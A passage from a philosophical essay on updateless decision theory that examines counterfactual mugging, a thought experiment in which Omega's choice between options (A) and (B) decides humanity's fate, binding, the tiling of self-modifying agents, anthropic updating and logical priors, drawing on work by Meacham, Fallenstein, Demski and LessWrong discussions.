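Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to do this. If she could bind herself, she might commit to the first million pieces and no more. Without that ability she suffers, but they attribute this to her "inability to self bind" rather than to irrationality. In their view, people face particular decisions at particular times, and someone who gets each of them right has done all that decision theory can require.

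By the same reasoning, the person who keeps the $100 in Nesov's mugging makes no mistake. They would have liked to bind themselves before the toss, but they couldn't. On this view, the argument from stability fails even in the ordinary mugging, since an agent's wish to rewrite itself shows only that binding is useful.

Meacham (2010) disagrees in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He attributes to them a "Binding Principle", which holds that a bad result doesn't count against a decision rule if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham answers that Eve has more options when she can bind herself, so that is a different case, and the fact that she would do well in it doesn't justify a rule that ruins her when she can't. He grants that a rule can't be blamed for a result that every rule would produce without binding, but some rules keep Eve in the Garden without it.

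The Binding Principle probably couldn't help the person who chooses (A) in any case. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acts before the agent is born. A follower of causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets only a thousand dollars, even with the power to bind themselves, because no commitment they make can affect the prediction. Similarly, the power to bind themselves would have made no difference to someone who had always known the star's colour. So if the deaths of 999 purple-star humanities in every thousand count against choosing (A), the person's inability to bind themselves can't excuse those deaths.

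### What counts as an initial credence

Meacham's own alternative is "cohesive decision theory". A *credence* is a degree of belief, and a *comprehensive strategy* gives an act for every decision problem an agent could face. The theory tells the agent to find the strategy with the largest value of

Σ *ic*(*w* : CS) × *iu*(*w*)

and to perform the act that this strategy prescribes. The sum runs over every possible world *w*. The term *ic*(*w* : CS) is the agent's initial credence in *w* on the supposition that it follows strategy CS, and *iu*(*w*) is the value the agent initially gave to *w*. What the agent has learned since then can affect which act the strategy prescribes, but it has no effect on which strategy is best. The agent also doesn't need to have made any plan or commitment earlier.

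Meacham's theory judges strategies by the agent's initial credences, so its recommendation in the star case depends on what "initial" means. On the most literal reading, these are the credences the agent actually started with. A person who began life with no idea of the star's colour should then choose (B), while an AI built with knowledge of the colour should choose (A).

Meacham finds this reading uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to give such importance to an agent's first credences. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. An agent learns a star's colour from evidence, so ur-priors leave the colour uncertain. Given the odds Omega describes, both the person and the AI should then choose (B).

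People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem are often taunted with "why ain't you rich?" In a footnote, Meacham discusses a case close to that of the star, in which an agent's initial credences already include what is in the boxes. He argues that the taunt has no force against this agent, because it works only against people who could once have expected to end up richer by choosing differently. An AI that has known the star's colour from the start can give its critics the same answer. A human who learned the colour by looking up can give this answer only if their credences at birth don't count.

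Meacham also has a counterpart to reflective stability. A rule recommends itself from the perspective of someone with certain credences and values if, from that perspective, it rates following itself among the best strategies. He shows that evidential and causal decision theory both fail this test from some reasonable perspectives. In the star case, a rule that updates fails the test for someone who understands the terms but hasn't seen the star, and passes it for anyone who has.

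Some people object that an agent should act on its current credences rather than its initial ones. Meacham replies that this objection assumes the standard theory is correct, and that we should accept his rule to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. By that standard, the star case gives his rule little support, since the rule requires someone who knows that the coin landed heads to destroy humanity.

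Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) return to Eve's apple in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. A swindler can drain money from agents like Eve, although their preferences have no obvious defect. Bartha et al. conclude that if neither binding nor any other remedy works, then it is invalid to argue that people are irrational because someone could exploit them. Fallenstein's example involves only two choices, though, so one can doubt such arguments in infinite cases and still think hers succeeds.

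### When updateless agents approve of their successors

Until recently, the claim that updateless agents are stable rested mostly on informal reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) tries to prove it. In the paper, an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them over time, as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

Their results cover two forms of Wei Dai's theory. An agent using UDT 1.0, his original version, chooses the best act for each observation separately. An agent using UDT 1.1, which Dai introduced in 2010, chooses a whole policy at once. The two agents can act differently if you ask each one twice to press a red or a green button, tell it which attempt it is on, and erase its memory of the first attempt before the second. Each agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. The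 UDT 1.1 agent presses green both times. The UDT 1.0 agent may press red if it expects to press red on the other attempt.

For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues need only assume that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected value. Any policy that involves self-rewriting then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because a single calculation fixes every act and the earlier agent never has to trust a later one.

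Their simpler theorem for UDT 1.0 adds the assumption that the agent never gets stuck as it might with the red button. They consider this a bold assumption that does too much of the work. A more detailed theorem replaces it, and needs all of the following:

- Each rewriting changes the response to exactly one observation and can't force further rewriting.
- Rewriting a response is worth the same as only appearing to do so while already having the new response.
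- The agent is certain that its best response to one observation, taken alone, is also part of the best pair of responses.
- It knows that it follows UDT 1.0, although it may not know what it will choose.
- It expects to do at least as well knowing only that a later choice will be the best one as it would knowing which choice that is.

They compare the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches and call the limits on rewriting severe.

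Even if we grant every assumption, the theorems don't favour (B). They measure expected value by a fixed prior and place no condition on what that prior contains. Suppose two agents use UDT 1.1 in the star case, one with a prior of 0.999 for tails and one whose prior already includes the ordinary star. Omega responds only to what they would choose, so the world is fair to both and neither has a reason to rewrite itself. The first agent chooses (B), while the second chooses (A) because it starts out knowing the colour. The theorems also prove stability only for certain updateless agents. A proof that a stable agent must choose (B) would have to show that no other kind of agent is stable, and son of CDT is a counterexample.

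Demski and colleagues also discuss when an updateless agent should act as if it had updated. In their example, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and you see some practice tosses before the real one. On heads Omega asks you for $10, and on tails it may give you $100. If Omega considers only what you would do after the practice tosses you actually saw, you should estimate the bias from them and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. But if Omega's reward depends on how you would respond to every set of practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay no matter which tosses you saw.

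The general rule resembles Dai's condition for ignoring a world, but it allows the agent's response to have a negligible effect there, rather than requiring no effect at all. The star case fails even this looser condition if the agent's prior leaves the star's colour open.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript online by June 2026, continues work on these theorems by weakening the assumption that Demski and colleagues compared to the chess move. It allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choices, provided the error shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. This makes the stable agent more realistic but does not determine its prior.

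In *Coherent Care*, Demski says he isn't arguing that UDT is the perfect decision theory. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry he edited in May 2026, describes one drawback, which is that an agent that always maximises expected value by its original prior "in some senses, does not learn". Open-minded versions of UDT let the agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on what it observes. Such an agent could choose either option in the star case, depending on whether it allows itself to learn the colour of Alpha Centauri.

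## Whether updating works when a choice affects who exists

An agent can be stable and still choose (A), so the wish to rewrite oneself doesn't settle the star case. On 28 February 2014, Fallenstein explained another reason for giving up her 2010 view. She had looked for a formal rule that captured her old intuition about updating, but every candidate had problems in cases where people's choices help determine whether they exist. She concluded for the time being that trying to update is hopeless in general and that people should choose by the prior, which in the star case means choosing (B).

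### A button that brings good news

In her example, Omega put you and some friends into suspended animation in 2014 and wakes you in 2100. It hands you a box with a red button. If you press the button you lose a dollar, and if you leave it alone you lose nothing. (Fallenstein's original button did something far worse. After a reader complained, she agreed that a dollar would have made the point just as well.)

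Omega then explains why you have the button. While you slept, humanity either flourished with the help of a friendly AI or wiped itself out. Omega also predicted whether you would press the button if you had it. It gave you the button if humanity flourished and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity died out and it predicted that you would not. Otherwise, Omega would still have woken you in 2100, but without a button.

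Fallenstein thinks the correct answer is plainly not to press the button. Omega's prediction had no influence on whether humanity survived, so being the kind of person who presses the button affects only when you get it and whether you lose a dollar.

But Omega hardly ever makes a mistake, so if you press, humanity has almost certainly flourished, and if you don't, you and your friends are almost certainly the last people alive. Someone who judges each option by how good the world probably is, given that they take it, will press.

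You are alive in 2100 with or without the button, but your choice affects whether there is a version of you that holds it and has to decide. Below, "the chooser" means that version.

### Three rules and their scores

SUDT needs no information about who exists where. Fallenstein compared it with two rules that do. They use an *existence measure*, *m*(*w*, π), which here is 1 if the chooser exists in world *w* under policy π and 0 otherwise. With *u* for the value of the outcome, the rules tell you to choose the policy with the highest score on these formulas:

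- naive Bayesian rule: Σ *P*(*w*) × *m*(*w*, π) × *u* / Σ *P*(*w*) × *m*(*w*, π)
- pseudo-Bayesian rule: Σ *P*(*w*) × *m*(*w*, π) × *u*
- SUDT: Σ *P*(*w*) × *u*

The naive rule is ordinary updating. It calculates a policy's expected value given that the chooser exists under that policy. The pseudo-Bayesian rule keeps the prior unchanged and sets the value of every world without the chooser to zero.

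Suppose humanity had an even chance of flourishing and Omega's prediction is wrong one time in a hundred, whatever happened to humanity. Let survival be worth 1,000, extinction 0, and the lost dollar −1. There are then four possible worlds:

| World | Prior | If you would press | If you would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity flourished, Omega right | 0.495 | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
| Humanity flourished, Omega wrong | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
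| Humanity died out, Omega right | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Humanity died out, Omega wrong | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

The pseudo-Bayesian rule counts only the worlds with a button, so pressing scores 0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1 = 494.5 and refusing scores 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. The naive rule divides both figures by 0.5, the chance of getting the button. SUDT counts every row, including the worlds without a button.

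| Rule | Press | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayesian | 989 | 10 |
| Pseudo-Bayesian | 494.5 | 5 |
| SUDT | 499.5 | 500 |

### Where the missing value went

Humanity flourishes in half of all cases whether you would press or refuse. The two policies differ in how much of that flourishing happens in worlds without a button, and the naive and pseudo-Bayesian rules leave out such worlds. Those worlds contribute 5 to the total if you would press and 495 if you would refuse. Adding these amounts to the pseudo-Bayesian scores gives SUDT's scores of 499.5 for pressing and 500 for refusing.

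So the person who refuses seems to do badly because Omega gives them no button in most of the flourishing worlds. On these figures, someone who follows either rule will press as long as their loss from pressing is less than 980, which is nearly as bad as the end of humanity.

The naive and pseudo-Bayesian rules rank the options the same way because the chance of getting the button is 0.5 under both policies, and dividing two scores by the same number doesn't change which is larger. The two rankings always match when the chooser's existence doesn't depend on the policy, since the denominator of the naive formula is then the same for every policy. In such cases the pseudo-Bayesian rule is just another way of updating.

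The bad advice comes from combining updating with treating one's own choice as evidence. Under the naive rule, the probability that humanity flourished is 99 per cent if you press and 1 per cent if you refuse. A causal decision theorist would use a single probability for both options, because pressing has no effect on what happened to humanity. If that probability is *c*, pressing is worth 1,000*c* − 1 and refusing is worth 1,000*c*, so they refuse whatever *c* is, even if they count the button as evidence when settling on *c*. However, Fallenstein was looking for a rule that allows for the kind of influence found in Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theory ignores.

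### The value of not existing

Someone could adopt the pseudo-Bayesian rule because it describes what they really care about, and they should then press even according to SUDT. But Fallenstein thought these preferences "wacky". Such a person doesn't care at all about someone who was exactly like them until five seconds ago and then didn't receive a button.

Others might use the rule only as a mathematical device for updating, but she objects that their answer can then depend on where they put zero. Utilities normally have no natural zero, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change which choice is best. Under the pseudo-Bayesian rule it can, because the rule assigns zero to worlds without the chooser, whatever the other values are.

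In Fallenstein's example, Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. Suppose that Omega never errs, and that the world is worth 10 with the agent and 12 without it. SUDT favours not pressing, but the pseudo-Bayesian rule scores pressing at 10 and not pressing at 0, so an agent following that rule presses. If we subtract 20 from every value, the world is worth −10 with the agent and −8 without it. SUDT still favours not pressing, but the pseudo-Bayesian rule now scores pressing at −10 and not pressing at 0, so it favours not pressing too.

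In the comments on *SUDT*, Fallenstein explained that this bothered her because a value for not existing means nothing in terms of updating. If she had adopted the rule only to express her intuitions about updating, it would be very odd for such a number to affect her decisions. The naive rule avoids this problem, but its formula for the score of an agent that wouldn't press divides zero by zero, because that agent never exists.

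### Updating under an ordinary star

These difficulties don't arise in the star case. The person who sees an ordinary star exists on heads and doesn't exist on tails, whether they would choose (A) or (B). The naive rule gives (A) a score of 1 and (B) a score of 0, and the pseudo-Bayesian rule gives them 0.001 and 0. Moving the zero point adds the same amount to both scores.

Updating is therefore well defined here, and it favours (A). The button case can support (B) only if the same rule has to cover both cases. It is reasonable to want a single rule, particularly when designing an AI that might face either case. Even then, defending (B) requires ruling out a repair that Fallenstein mentioned and quickly set aside.

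We can repair updating by discarding a world only if the chooser doesn't exist there under any policy. In the button case, each of the four worlds has a button under one policy or the other, so we keep them all and reach the same result as SUDT, which is to refuse. In the star case, nobody sees an ordinary star on tails under either policy, so we discard the tails world and (A) is the better choice.

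Fallenstein called this "very ad hoc", and thought it odd that the result could depend on which actions we list. Adding an option to the star case shows the problem. Suppose Omega states its rules but leaves you to work out from the star how the coin landed. You may also choose (C), which destroys humanity in either world. If Omega predicted (C), it leaves the star ordinary on tails too, and offers you the same choice there.

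Nobody has a reason to choose (C), but adding it changes the advice from (A) to (B). With (C) available, there is a policy under which someone sees an ordinary star on tails, so the repaired rule keeps the tails world and recommends (B), by 0.999 to 0.001. This is hard to defend, because a person who is sure they won't choose (C) can still infer from the ordinary star that the coin landed heads. It might help to count only the policies that the agent could seriously consider, but then we'd need a way to identify those policies before comparing them.

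So Fallenstein had good reason to be dissatisfied with the repair. But in the original star case, (A) and (B) are the only options, and the repair handles both that case and the button. Its oddness in other cases is a reason to look for a better rule, though it seems a weak reason to choose (B).

### The million in plain view

One of Fallenstein's readers thought the naive answer to the button case was correct, at least for anyone who takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. In both cases you treat your own choice as a sign of something already settled. Another reader suggested comparing her green-sky mugging with the better-known "transparent" form of Newcomb's problem.

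In the transparent form, you can see into both boxes. One contains $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if it predicted that you would leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) works through this with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. Agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory take both boxes when they see the million, and their expected winnings are $11,000. They would commit in advance to leaving the thousand if they could, because that would raise their expected winnings to $990,010. An agent that acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting has the same expected winnings, even if it never had the chance to commit.

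Here the naive and pseudo-Bayesian rules disagree, because your policy affects how likely you are to see a full box:

| Rule | Leave the thousand | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayesian | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Pseudo-Bayesian | $990,000 | $10,010 |
| SUDT | $990,010 | $11,000 |

The pseudo-Bayesian rule favours the more profitable choice, but only because we measured from $0. If we instead count each result as a shortfall from $2,000,000, the score is −$990,000 for leaving the thousand and −$9,990 for taking both, so the rule favours taking both.

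A reply to the reader who would press the button proposed a test: ask what policy you should commit to before the whole story begins. In Newcomb's problem you should commit to taking one box, because that makes Omega put the million in it. Committing to press the button has no such benefit. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, about 990 of every thousand people who would take one box find the million, compared with about 10 of every thousand who would take both. But about half of the people who would press the button live in a world where humanity flourished, and so do about half of those who would refuse.

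This is a good reply to the reader, because the cases differ once we count the people who never receive a button. It helps less with the star, where the answer depends on whether the story begins before or after people have seen the sky.

The repaired rule also leaves the thousand behind, because a person who sees the million exists under some policy whether Omega was right or wrong. The four rules give this advice:

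| | Naive | Pseudo-Bayesian | Repaired | SUDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Press | Press | Refuse | Refuse |
| Million in view | Take both | Leave the thousand | Leave the thousand | Leave the thousand |
| Star case | (A) | (A) | (A) | (B) |

The repaired rule does have a drawback in Nesov's mugging. In the heads world, nobody hears that the coin landed tails, whatever their policy, so someone who follows the rule when Omega asks for the $100 will keep it.

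### Owing one's existence to a choice

A third reader asked whether the button case differs in principle from the smoking lesion. In that puzzle, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Choosing to smoke is evidence that you will get cancer, but it doesn't affect your health. Pressing the button is likewise evidence of something good about humanity, but it doesn't help bring that about.

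The comparison matters because people can easily mistake evidence about their existence for influence over it. *You're in Newcomb's Box* begins with an Omega that offers you one or both of two boxes, each containing $100. You then learn that a god called Prometheus made you from a blueprint, and that he used only the blueprints of people he expected to take a single box. You already exist, so taking both gets you an extra $100. But if everyone reasoned that way, and Prometheus could foresee it, he would have created almost no one.

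*You're in Newcomb's Box* then replaces Prometheus with natural selection. You exist because your ancestors' genes were good at producing descendants, so perhaps anyone who takes one box should feel obliged to have many children. A critic replied that this case is like the smoking lesion problem. Your efforts to have children are evidence about your genes, and those genes contributed to your existence, but defying your instincts doesn't change whether you were born. Prometheus is different because he predicts the decision you are making.

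In the star case Omega also predicts the decision itself, but the prediction has no influence on whether anyone sees an ordinary star.

### Thinking you might be the prediction

Some philosophers have tried to keep both updating and causal decision theory by changing what the agent believes about where it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts with the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real person facing the boxes or a simulation the predictor is running. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to supply the million. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. Taking one box is then better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, even on a causal view.

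Cooper and colleagues use a "dependence function" to describe how other parts of the world respond to an agent's policy. For example, it might give the chance that a twin cooperates for each chance that you do. If the function is smooth enough, one can give a causal agent beliefs under which the policy that was best beforehand is one of those it can endorse. For some problems where the function jumps, no reasonable set of beliefs will always achieve this.

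They also suggest that you might identify with a prediction even when nobody runs a simulation. If something is going to act exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as a copy of yourself. In the star case, this would have the same effect as a conscious simulation run before the toss, so even an agent who updates and reasons causally would have good reason to choose (B).

But this all depends on accepting that you could *be* an unconscious forecast of what you would do under an ordinary star. Someone looking at the sky may reasonably deny this, and anyone who accepts it is already much of the way to Fallenstein's own argument for (B).

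### Updating and accepting the consequences

One can also keep the naive rule and press the button. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) defends evidential agents who update "anthropically", meaning on their own existence and their place in the world. DiGiovanni admits that such agents will sometimes act to get good news about who exists, and that this is pretty counterintuitive. But he thinks it is no worse than what evidential decision theory already requires in cases like the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail, where he is willing to accept it.

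XOR blackmail has the same structure as the button. A perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for money only if either a disaster has struck or you will pay, but not both. Once you have the letter, paying means there was no disaster and refusing means there was. Omega likewise gives you the button only if either humanity has died out or it predicted that you would press, but not both. By DiGiovanni's reasoning, a person who wakes up with the button and has made no earlier commitment should press it. He adds that evidential agents can commit beforehand not to pay the blackmailer, and by SUDT's figures they should also commit to refusing the button.

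He spends the most time on the objection that these agents can knowingly accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. The objection uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. If it lands heads they wake her once, and if it lands tails they wake her twice, and she can't tell which waking is which. On Sunday they offer her a bet that pays slightly more than $15 on heads and costs slightly less than $15 on tails. At each waking they offer her another bet that costs slightly less than $20 on heads and pays slightly more than $5 on tails.

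The Sunday bet is slightly favourable. When Beauty wakes, she may give tails a probability of two thirds, because two of the three possible wakings happen on tails. As an evidential agent, she also expects to accept the bet at both wakings if the coin landed tails, so she counts a total gain of just over $10 on tails. A two-thirds chance of that gain slightly outweighs a one-third chance of losing just under $20, so she accepts. She ends up about $5 poorer overall however the coin landed. Critics say she has counted the extra waking twice, in the probability and again in the winnings.

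DiGiovanni replies that Beauty should commit on Sunday to accepting only the Sunday bet, if she can. If she can't, then when she wakes she is deciding only whether to take the bet in front of her, not choosing a plan for the whole experiment. Given what she now believes, that bet is a good one. Armstrong reached the related conclusion that betting arguments of this kind work only if we specify how much Beauty's later selves care about one another and assume that she can bind them.

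Another part of the defence is that failing to update can lose money. Ten people are in a room. God tosses a fair coin and gives a red jacket to one person chosen at random if it lands heads, or to all ten if it lands tails. Each person with a jacket may accept a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. You have a jacket and care only about your own money. If you don't treat the jacket as evidence, the deal looks worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. But a policy of accepting it loses 25 cents on average, because you had only a one-in-ten chance of getting a jacket on heads. If you do update, heads has a probability of 1/11, and you turn the deal down.

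This counts against people who keep their old probabilities and then judge the deal in isolation. It doesn't affect SUDT, which evaluates the policy from before God hands out the jackets and so also recommends refusing.

What DiGiovanni's defence implies about muggings also depends on whether you had committed. He compares Beauty's position with the view that you should pay in a counterfactual mugging if you had a chance to commit to it, but not if you were "born into" the problem. Once you know the result, he writes, the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". On this view, someone who committed before Nesov's toss would hand over the $100, but the person Nesov describes had no chance to commit and would keep it. In the star case everyone was born into the problem, so the answer is (A).

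Wei Dai raised a doubt about this in the comments. He argued that agents who can change themselves will often want to stop updating, so most decisions in the universe may eventually come from agents who don't update. If updating is correct, he thought, it would be strange for almost nobody to do it. DiGiovanni didn't find this strange, because those agents don't update only where their earlier selves or their makers had reasons to commit them to that. No one has made such a commitment for him, and he saw no reason to act as though someone had.

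## Which prior the agent should act on

Someone who declines to update still has to act on some probabilities, and it isn't obvious where a person in the star case would get them. Omega is the one who tells you that there was a coin, that its probability of tails was 0.999, and that a purple star would have marked tails. To arrive at (B), you have to use Omega's account of the game but ignore the result of the toss, although you learned both in the same conversation.

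| What you take into account | Probability that Omega's coin landed tails | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| The rules, Omega's report of heads and the star | 0 | (A) |
| Only the rules | 0.999 | (B) |
| Nothing | Close to 0, because such a game is very unlikely | Depends on what else might happen |

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) notes that people also leave out the result when they discuss Nesov's mugging. In the story, Omega tells you how the coin landed, but before applying updateless decision theory (UDT), people construct a prior in which it could land either way. Demski calls this "extrapolating" a problem into a prior and thinks the step deserves much more study.

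A commenter on LessWrong asked why we should set aside our knowledge of the toss but not our knowledge of the whole game, and answered that there is no reason to treat them differently. A fully updateless agent sets aside everything it has learned and decides in advance how it would respond to any situation. On this view, we keep the rules and set aside only the result to make the problem small enough to solve.

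The shortcut often gives the right answer. Suppose that, before any evidence, the chance of Omega's playing the star game is one in a million. (B) is worth 0.999 millionths and (A) is worth 0.001 millionths. The one-in-a-million chance reduces both values by the same factor, so (B) is still 999 times better. You don't have to believe Omega's rules while ignoring its coin, because you update on neither. You use Omega's speech only to identify the situation you are choosing a response for.

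That is a good answer to the charge of drawing the line arbitrarily, but it requires you to count every world in which your response to the speech matters, including worlds where the speech is false. Imagine an impostor who has Omega's powers and tells the same story but never tossed a coin. It creates a friendly AI if you answer (A) and destroys humanity if you answer (B). Suppose the prior makes this impostor a hundred times less likely than Omega. Omega makes its speech in only one game in a thousand, so about 91 per cent of the people who hear it are listening to the impostor. By the prior, (B) is still better, at 0.999 millionths against 0.011 millionths for (A), so an updateless agent would choose (B) while believing that there was probably never any coin.

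Everyone in Fallenstein's story knows that Omega never lies. This rules out the impostor, but not a different predictor who never speaks to you.

### A rival who rewards refusal

Nesov's commenters invented No-mega, who pays people for being ready to refuse Omega. Suppose the star case has such a rival, with the same power over humanity as Omega. The rival tosses no coin and never appears. It predicts what you would choose if Omega came to you under an ordinary star and reported heads. If it predicts (A), it creates a friendly AI, and if it predicts (B), it destroys humanity.

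Suppose again that Omega's game has a prior probability of one in a million, and that Omega and the rival never both exist. Then (A) is worth 0.001 millionths plus the rival's probability, and (B) is worth 0.999 millionths.

| Prior probability of the rival, in millionths | Value of (A), in millionths | Value of (B), in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.999 |
| 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
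| 2 | 2.001 | 0.999 |

(B) stops being the best choice when the rival is 0.998 times as likely as Omega. A more lopsided coin raises this threshold only slightly. If heads had a chance of one in a million, the threshold would be 0.999998. It can never reach 1, so when the rival is exactly as likely as Omega, (A) is the better choice however strongly the coin favours tails.

One LessWrong user argued on these grounds that UDT doesn't require you to pay in Nesov's mugging. The user assigned Omega and the rival a probability of 0.5 each. Being ready to pay then has an expected value of 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475, while being ready to refuse has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000.

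You would be updating if you ignored the rival because you have met Omega instead, which is the natural reply here, as it was with No-mega. Wei Dai's condition for ignoring a world was that your response makes no difference there, but your response to Omega determines what the rival does. A defender of (B) who ignores the rival because Omega is the one who appeared has no good answer to a defender of (A) who ignores the tails world because the star in the sky is the ordinary one.

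An updateless agent's prior must therefore give it a reason to think the rival less likely. In *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, another LessWrong discussion, one contributor said that an agent with a broad prior pays precisely because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers.

A prior that favours simplicity can support that. Solomonoff's prior, a standard idealisation, halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit that a program needs to describe it. A description of the rival must include Omega's game, since the rival acts on what you would do in it. If that takes 100 extra bits, the rival is 2^100 times less likely than Omega. In the star case, one extra bit would be enough, because it would make the rival half as likely as Omega and (B) requires only a ratio below 0.998.

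This works against a rival defined by Omega's game, but less well against a world that rewards updating in general. Demski imagines a Lizard World, whose lizard inhabitants value updating for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy agrees with it. An updateless agent that began with a 50 per cent chance of finding itself there will refuse muggings on Earth if the lizards' rewards are large enough. A description of the lizards needn't mention Alpha Centauri, so they may well be simpler than Omega. Lizard World also needn't be likely to affect the choice. If Omega's game has a one-in-a-million chance and the lizards' reward is worth as much as a friendly AI, a one-in-a-million chance of Lizard World is enough to make (A) better, provided that choosing (B) would forfeit the reward.

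One of Demski's readers doubted that this is a special problem for UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might give a high prior probability to a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples, and would then never eat one. Demski agreed that this is a difficulty for everyone, but thought it is significantly worse for UDT. An agent that updates can stop worrying about Lizard World once it sees that it lives on Earth, but an updateless agent can't.

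Another reader suggested that the lizards might cancel out, since for every world that rewards a policy there may be one that punishes it. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case. But he still expected that an agent with a broad prior would often act more on imaginary possibilities than on what it knows about its own world, unless somebody designed the prior to prevent this.

Another response is to exclude such beings by stipulation. A critic of the rival argument noted that if one can add a rival to any thought experiment, one can get any answer one likes, in the prisoner's dilemma as easily as in the mugging. A contributor to the same discussion of UDT held that thought experiments test particular features of a theory, so if a broad prior favoured anti-muggers, we should change the experiment. This seems fair as a rule for reading puzzles, and (B) comes out ahead when the prior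 contains only the story's two worlds. But the advice to choose (B) then holds for an agent whose prior somebody has tailored to the story. One commenter added that interference from elsewhere in the prior matters more when the problem itself is less likely, and this problem is very unlikely.

### A coin, an urn and the date of an estimate

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), a post by the LessWrong user MBlume, replaces Omega's coin, which has a known probability, with a marble whose colour you can only estimate. Omega looks into an urn that holds either a red or a blue marble. If the marble is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000 units of value. If it is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units, provided it predicted that you would have paid had the marble been blue. You have studied the urn for years, and your estimate has gone up and down. Without your knowledge, other people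 have been running a prediction market on the colour, and Omega now shows you a chart of its prices. The problem is which probability you should use to decide whether to pay.

If red has probability *r*, being ready to pay is worth 1,000 × (2*r* − 1). Suppose you put red at 60 per cent in January and 40 per cent in June, and the market closed at 70 per cent. Being ready to pay is worth 200 by your January estimate, −200 by your June estimate and 400 by the market's. All three estimates date from before Omega spoke, but being ready to pay is worthwhile only by the January and market estimates.

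A commenter answered that a marble already in an urn is as random as a coin toss, as long as you don't know its colour. The hard part is deciding what counts as already known, since a look into the urn after Omega has announced the colour can't count. The commenter compared this to hindsight in the law, where courts have to judge people by what they could have known at the time.

The fully updateless answer is to choose a plan using a prior from before all the estimates, one that covers every way the evidence might have come in. Your later evidence then determines only which part of the plan you carry out. You no longer have to choose between January and June, but the result depends on a starting prior that you never consciously held.

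The star is like a marble in a glass urn, in that everybody could see its colour without knowing that the colour meant anything. Demski also questions whether Omega's figure of 0.999 should count as "the" prior. The figure is easy to accept because it describes the coin's bias, and a bias seems more objective than a person's opinion. But on a thoroughly subjective view of probability, no coin is really fair or biased. It lands one way or the other, and the odds describe our ignorance. If accuracy were all that mattered in a prior, the best one would give heads a probability of 1, and (A) would follow. Anyone who prefers 0.999 must therefore judge priors by something besides accuracy.

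Demski tentatively suggests that we call a coin fair when we can naturally see the toss as one of a long series that lands heads about half the time and has no pattern we could exploit. On this view, Omega's toss belongs with tosses that land tails 999 times in 1,000. This explains where the 999 in 1,000 figure comes from, but a defender of (A) can reply that the toss also belongs with the tosses that left Alpha Centauri alone, which all landed heads.

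### When the rewarded world is impossible

Fallenstein's 2010 scenario used a digit of pi instead of a coin. We can match the odds of the star case by having Omega look at three consecutive digits of pi, starting at position 10^100. If they are 000, Omega appears and offers you (A) or (B). Otherwise, it turns the star purple and acts on its prediction.

You can't calculate the digits, so before taking the star into account you would give 000 a one in a thousand chance. This is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about something that follows from what you know but that you haven't worked out. Uncertainty about a coin is *empirical*, because you couldn't remove it by calculating from what you know. The arithmetic is the same for both, so (B) is still the better option under the prior.

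But the ordinary star now proves that the digits are 000. A world in which the coin landed tails merely never came about, whereas a world in which those digits of pi are 417 is a contradiction, like one in which 2 + 2 = 5. If you chose (B), you would destroy real people for the sake of people who could not have existed.

The change also weakens the case for (B). The idea that every possible world may exist no longer gives the agent a reason to help the people under the purple star, because no possible world has a different pi. In 2010, Fallenstein described an AI that presses the button as one that "wins big in a certain logically impossible world, and destroys humanity".

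*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), by the LessWrong user cousin_it, nevertheless makes a serious argument for treating digits of pi like coin flips. An AI has to write a successor program that will face Nesov's mugging, with the millionth digit of pi in place of the coin. The AI can't calculate the digit, but its successor will be able to. The AI must decide whether the successor should pay. Writing a successor that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and at even odds the AI should accept. The successor must then pay if the digit is even, although this will be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

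cousin_it found the conclusion startling. It seems to require a permanent "logical prior", a fixed set of degrees of concern for worlds that the agent may later prove impossible. The argument depends on the AI's ignorance when it writes the program, though, so it doesn't reach a builder who has already seen the ordinary star.

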